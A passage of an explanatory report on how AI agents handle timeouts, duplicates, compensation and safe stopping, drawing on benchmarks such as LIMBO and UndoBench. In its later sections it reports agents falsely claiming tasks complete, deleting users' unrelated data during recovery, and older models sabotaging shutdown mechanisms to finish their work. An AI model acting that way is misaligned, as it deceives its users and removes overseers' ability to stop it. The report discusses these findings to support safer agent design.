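A more careful search would not help. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves this for services that cannot recognise a repeated request. Suppose that whenever the original request is lost, an agent's method always gets the invoice created within some time T after the timeout. The agent must then send a second request within that time. Now suppose the original request was only delayed and arrives more than T after the timeout. Every search the agent makes before sending again gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends a second request in this case too, and the customer gets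 two invoices.

The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the longest time a request can stay in flight, though few services publish that limit. If the limit is Δ, and new invoices take up to λ to appear in searches, the agent can wait Δ + λ after the timeout and then trust the search results.

### Making a repeat harmless

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that some payment services already accept. The agent attaches a key, such as "invoice-7731", to its original request and reuses it if it sends the request again. Whichever copy arrives first creates the invoice. When another arrives, the service recognises the key and returns the original result. The agent can keep sending until it gets a reply, without having to work out whether an earlier request succeeded.

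This only works if the invoicing service supports keys, the agent uses the same key each time, and the key has not expired. Agents do not always choose the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered models an extra key alongside the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

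Some actions, such as setting the customer's record to "invoiced", are harmless to repeat without a key.

### Whether better models prevent duplicates

LIMBO, the benchmark in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measures how much duplicates depend on the model, the program that runs it and the services it calls. It simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and checks each agent's actions against a hidden ledger of effects. The experiment covered twelve kinds of fault in 25,930 runs, using nine models from September 2026 or earlier, three agent programs in real use and a minimal one.

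When an action worked but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still in flight, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The duplication rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, because the agent sees no error in that case and has no reason to check.

When an immediate check could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. When it could not, the model accounted for 8% and the service's own rules for 81%. The program that ran the agent accounted for almost none in either case. So a company that often gets duplicates from delayed requests should ask its suppliers for keys before it pays for a better model.

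LIMBO's standard services accept keys for only two of eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat. The experiment also tested a version in which all of them did. These are the duplicate rates for four models together:

| Fault | Standard services | Keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---:|---:|
| The action worked, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The request was still in flight | 61% | 9% |
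| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of those repeats caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came mainly from agents that had sent the original request without a key.

Waiting worked well when the delay was short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs. Using keys, with software to attach them, succeeded in 94% and took about a minute and a half per task.

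A search tool sometimes led to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of unkeyed actions when they could look them up, but only 13% when they could not. Without a search tool, they usually asked a human operator, who knew whether the action had gone through. With one, they relied on search results, which could not show a request still in flight.

Many programs automatically resend failed requests before the model sees an error. In LIMBO, these automatic retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn them off for payments and messages unless the service accepts idempotency keys.

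These rates depend on delays that the benchmark's designer chose, and every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once. When that instruction was removed in a matched comparison, the duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%, so agents with ordinary instructions may do worse.

### Faults before, during and after a change

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) asked in *UndoBench* whether an agent that can do a task can also recover when something breaks. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and counted recovery only where the normal run had succeeded. Otherwise, an agent that couldn't do the task at all would look like one that recovers badly.

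In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 84% of normal runs. When a change had gone through but the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 47% of the cases they could normally handle.

The researchers then used Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 to vary the timing of the fault. On four tasks with several internal stages, the recovery rates were:

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Change made, confirmation lost |
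|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local log, then try again | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All four methods work equally well before anything has changed, so the extra machinery is wasted at that stage. The local log helped little because it recorded what the agent had sent, not what the service had done.

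Many of the services ignored keys, which is why keys look useless in this table. When Sah and colleagues made every service in their twelve test tasks honour keys, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

A fault partway through is harder, because the service is in neither its old state nor its new one. Checking helped with only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see that the new version already existed and only had to direct visitors to it. Checking is of little use if the agent has no permitted way to repair what it finds. In another task, a change to a code repository left a lock file that blocked any further change, and the agent's recovery method had no way to remove it.

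This comparison used only four tasks and one fault per run, and the researchers added the checking method after the main study. The large differences between columns are more informative than the small ones between methods.

### When the recovery does the harm

Those experiments used injected faults. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) looked for failures that agents had caused themselves, using recordings from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write short programs to operate simulated apps. A program might add an item to a cart, create an address and then crash while placing the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the whole program and runs it again, although the item is already in the cart and the address already exists.

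Trofimov and Novikov drew a random sample of 200 such failures and compared the apps' databases before the failure, after it and at the end of the run. They could confirm partial execution and judge what followed in 143 cases. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusted for the sampling method, that is about a quarter of recoveries, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%.

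Twenty of the 30 were duplicates. In four, the agent deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a cart the user had filled earlier. In the other six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Some of these mistakes might have happened without the crash.

Most of the confirmed cases involved one shopping app, and more than half came from a single setup with the small model gpt-oss-20b. Only 9 of the 200 sampled failures involved models from 2026. The result is good evidence that recovery can be dangerous, but weak evidence of how often it is dangerous with today's best agents.

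In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked gpt-oss-20b to label each action so that the software could block repeats. This did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the same action a new label when it rewrote its program. The models in LIMBO usually kept the same label, but they were mostly stronger than gpt-oss-20b and were repeating a single request.

The software could instead treat two identical requests as the same action. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched legitimate repeats in 30 cases, for example when the agent had emptied a cart and needed to add the same item again. It is safer for the software to create one key for each intended action when the task begins and keep it through every rewrite. These keys still would not stop an agent from emptying the wrong cart the first time.

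### Robust Agent Compensation

If an agent cannot finish a task, it may be able to offset what it has done. Perera and colleagues' system, Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), does this with ordinary software, so that the model does not have to plan the clean-up. It works in four steps:

1. RAC records every tool call and its result in a log.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC tries it again.
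3. If that does not work, RAC asks a language model to find another tool that could do the job.
4. If there is none, RAC goes back through the log and runs a compensation for each completed step, starting with the most recent.

To cancel a flight, RAC needs a mapping from "book flight" to its compensating action, "cancel flight", and the confirmation number from the original booking. Developers can supply these mappings, or RAC can use a language model to infer them.

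Perera and colleagues tested RAC on customer-service tasks, in which an agent could succeed either by completing the request or by correctly handing it over without leaving side effects. The same kind of agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks without RAC and 97% with it. Its success rate rose from 90% to 100% on retail tasks and from 45% to 99% on telecoms tasks. SagaLLM, the older system that also works out compensations, was within two percentage points of RAC in each area, but RAC completed nearly all the telecoms tasks, while SagaLLM handed nearly all of them over. The researchers suspect that RAC's recovery instructions encouraged its agent to keep going, so its results may not be due to compensation alone.

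One of their harder tests is much closer to the all-or-nothing rule. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the unprotected agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but a dependable guarantee should not fail even once on a task this simple.

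Compensation can fail in several ways. A cancellation request can time out, leaving the agent with another unknown outcome. If the agent tries to delete an invoice before it has been created, it will find nothing to delete, and the invoice may appear a minute later. Zhu and colleagues' system therefore treats each compensation as a new action that needs its own evidence. It also does not undo a step while something else depends on it. For example, deleting an invoice after the customer has been told to pay it would confuse her.

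RAC has further weaknesses. If it cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a command that displays text on a screen, but wrong for one that sends an email. RAC also retries after a temporary failure, which is risky when the service accepts no key, as the invoice example shows. And it undoes the whole task, so a charity could lose its room and caterer because the florist was unavailable.

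### Choosing the next step from incomplete evidence

After a timeout, Zhu and colleagues' system keeps a list of every possible state that fits the evidence, and blocks any action that would break a rule in at least one of them. For the £480 invoice, the agent cannot send the request again without a key, because the original may have worked or may still be in progress. The agent can still search, wait, work on something that does not depend on the invoice, or ask a person. After each reply, the system removes the states that no longer fit.

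The researchers tested two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 simulated situations each, for a total of 58 pairs of runs. In each pair, the model saw only the evidence in one run and also saw a planning program's recommended next step in the other. The same software blocked unsafe actions in both runs.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks finished with proof of completion | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
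| Tasks actually finished by the deadline | 15 of 58 | 33 of 58 |
| Unsafe actions proposed and blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

In 21 pairs, only the run with advice succeeded, and the reverse never happened. Advice clearly helped these models. But in a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler sets of rules each finished 28 of 37 tasks, and the planner took far longer to choose its actions. A short list of rules might therefore have given equally useful advice, but the researchers did not test this.

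The system also started with a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including delays. A real agent rarely has such a list, and if a possibility is missing, an action that looks safe may be unsafe.

### What can replace atomicity

No single measure deals with all four obstacles:

| Measure | Obstacle it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do reversible steps first and one irreversible step last | Irreversible effects | The last step may time out |
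| Use idempotency keys | Unknown outcomes | Many services do not accept them |
| Run a compensation | Independent services | It may fail, and outsiders may already have reacted |
| Stop only at safe points | Harmful stops | A step may break before the next safe point |
| Finish the task instead of undoing it | Irreversible effects and harmful stops | Finishing may be impossible or cost too much |
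| Hand over to a person | Whatever the agent cannot resolve | The person may be too late or know too little |

A developer can often put the step that can't be undone last just by rearranging the task. The invoicing agent can create a deletable draft, mark the customer's record as "invoice pending", and only then issue and email the invoice in a single step. If either of the first two steps fails, the customer receives nothing. Atomix's gate for emails enforces the same order automatically.

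When a task needs two irreversible steps, the one more likely to fail should normally go first. Suppose the charity has to pay a nonrefundable deposit and email its guests, and the payment fails 10% of the time and the emails 1% of the time. If it sends the emails first, it will have invited people to a workshop without a room in 0.99 × 0.10, or 9.9%, of cases. If it pays first, it will have a room but no invitations in 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%, of cases, and it can usually send the emails later.

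### Deciding whether to repeat without a key

If a service accepts no key and the agent cannot wait or ask anyone, it has to choose between two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that the original request has worked or still will, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of leaving the action undone. Repeating is better when

qD < (1 − q)M,

which is the same as q < M/(D + M).

Suppose a payment to a supplier times out, and q is the probability that it went through. If the supplier never gets the money, the company owes a £40 late fee. If the supplier is paid twice, recovering the extra payment costs about £100 in staff time. The company should pay again only if q is below 40/140, or about 29%. A landlord's AI agent warning tenants about a gas leak should almost always resend the message, because a missed warning could be fatal and a repeated one is a minor nuisance.

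The owner should decide in advance which actions the agent may repeat.

### Where to stop

A safe stopping point is a state in which the agent could stop indefinitely without leaving anyone worse off than if it had never started. The clinic's agent reaches one after copying the bookings, before it switches off the old system, and the next when the new system is running. Between these two points, the clinic is better off if the agent carries on.

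The clinic can shorten that dangerous period by switching on the new system before it switches off the old one. Two patients might then book the same appointment, but a receptionist can sort that out by telephone.

Engineers and lawyers faced this problem long before AI agents. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. Even on an escalator, pressing the button without cause can injure riders. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state" but does not define that state. Perez examined forty laws and other instruments on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained what a stop must preserve or when the system may start again.

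*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversing an agent's actions in its definition of interruptibility, and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting effects when necessary. Including reversal is useful because halting the invoicing agent does not recall an invoice it has already sent.

Other guidance conflicts with finishing the task. A test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) requires an agent that receives a stop instruction to hold or cancel its queued actions, save its progress, report that it has paused and wait for permission to resume. The agent fails if it makes any further change of the kind it was working on. The clinic's agent would have to leave both booking systems off to pass.

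But an agent should not decide that its own task is too important to interrupt. Perez cites experiments in which some older models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish their work. Instead, when the clinic approves the task, it could also approve a short closing sequence for ordinary software to run. The person who presses "stop" would then choose between stopping at once and stopping at the next safe point. She needs both options, because she should not have to wait if the agent is copying patients' records to a stranger.

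Finishing also needs money and permission. If the clinic's move can only be completed with a £5,000 emergency service, the agent has to ask before buying it. An approval that expires halfway through the switch could leave the clinic stuck between its two systems, so permission to complete the closing sequence should last longer than permission to start it.

### Handing over to a person

An agent that has run out of safe options should ask someone for help, but its own account of events may be wrong. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. The account it hands over should therefore come from the software's log.

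Zhu and colleagues list what the record should contain. For the £480 invoice, a bookkeeper would need to know:

- which request the agent sent, when it sent it and whether it used a key
- what has definitely happened, which here is nothing, as the record is unchanged and the customer has had no email
- what is still uncertain, including whether an invoice exists or could yet appear
- what remains to be done
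- which actions are safe now, such as searching for the invoice, and which are not, such as creating another
- how much time and money the agent has already used

Without the warning about creating another invoice, the bookkeeper would probably look in the invoicing system, find nothing and create one by hand, which is the mistake the agent had just avoided. She may be able to phone the invoicing company and ask it to cancel the request, which the agent could not do. If she goes home at five and the invoice is due by midnight, the agent needs to ask her by the afternoon.
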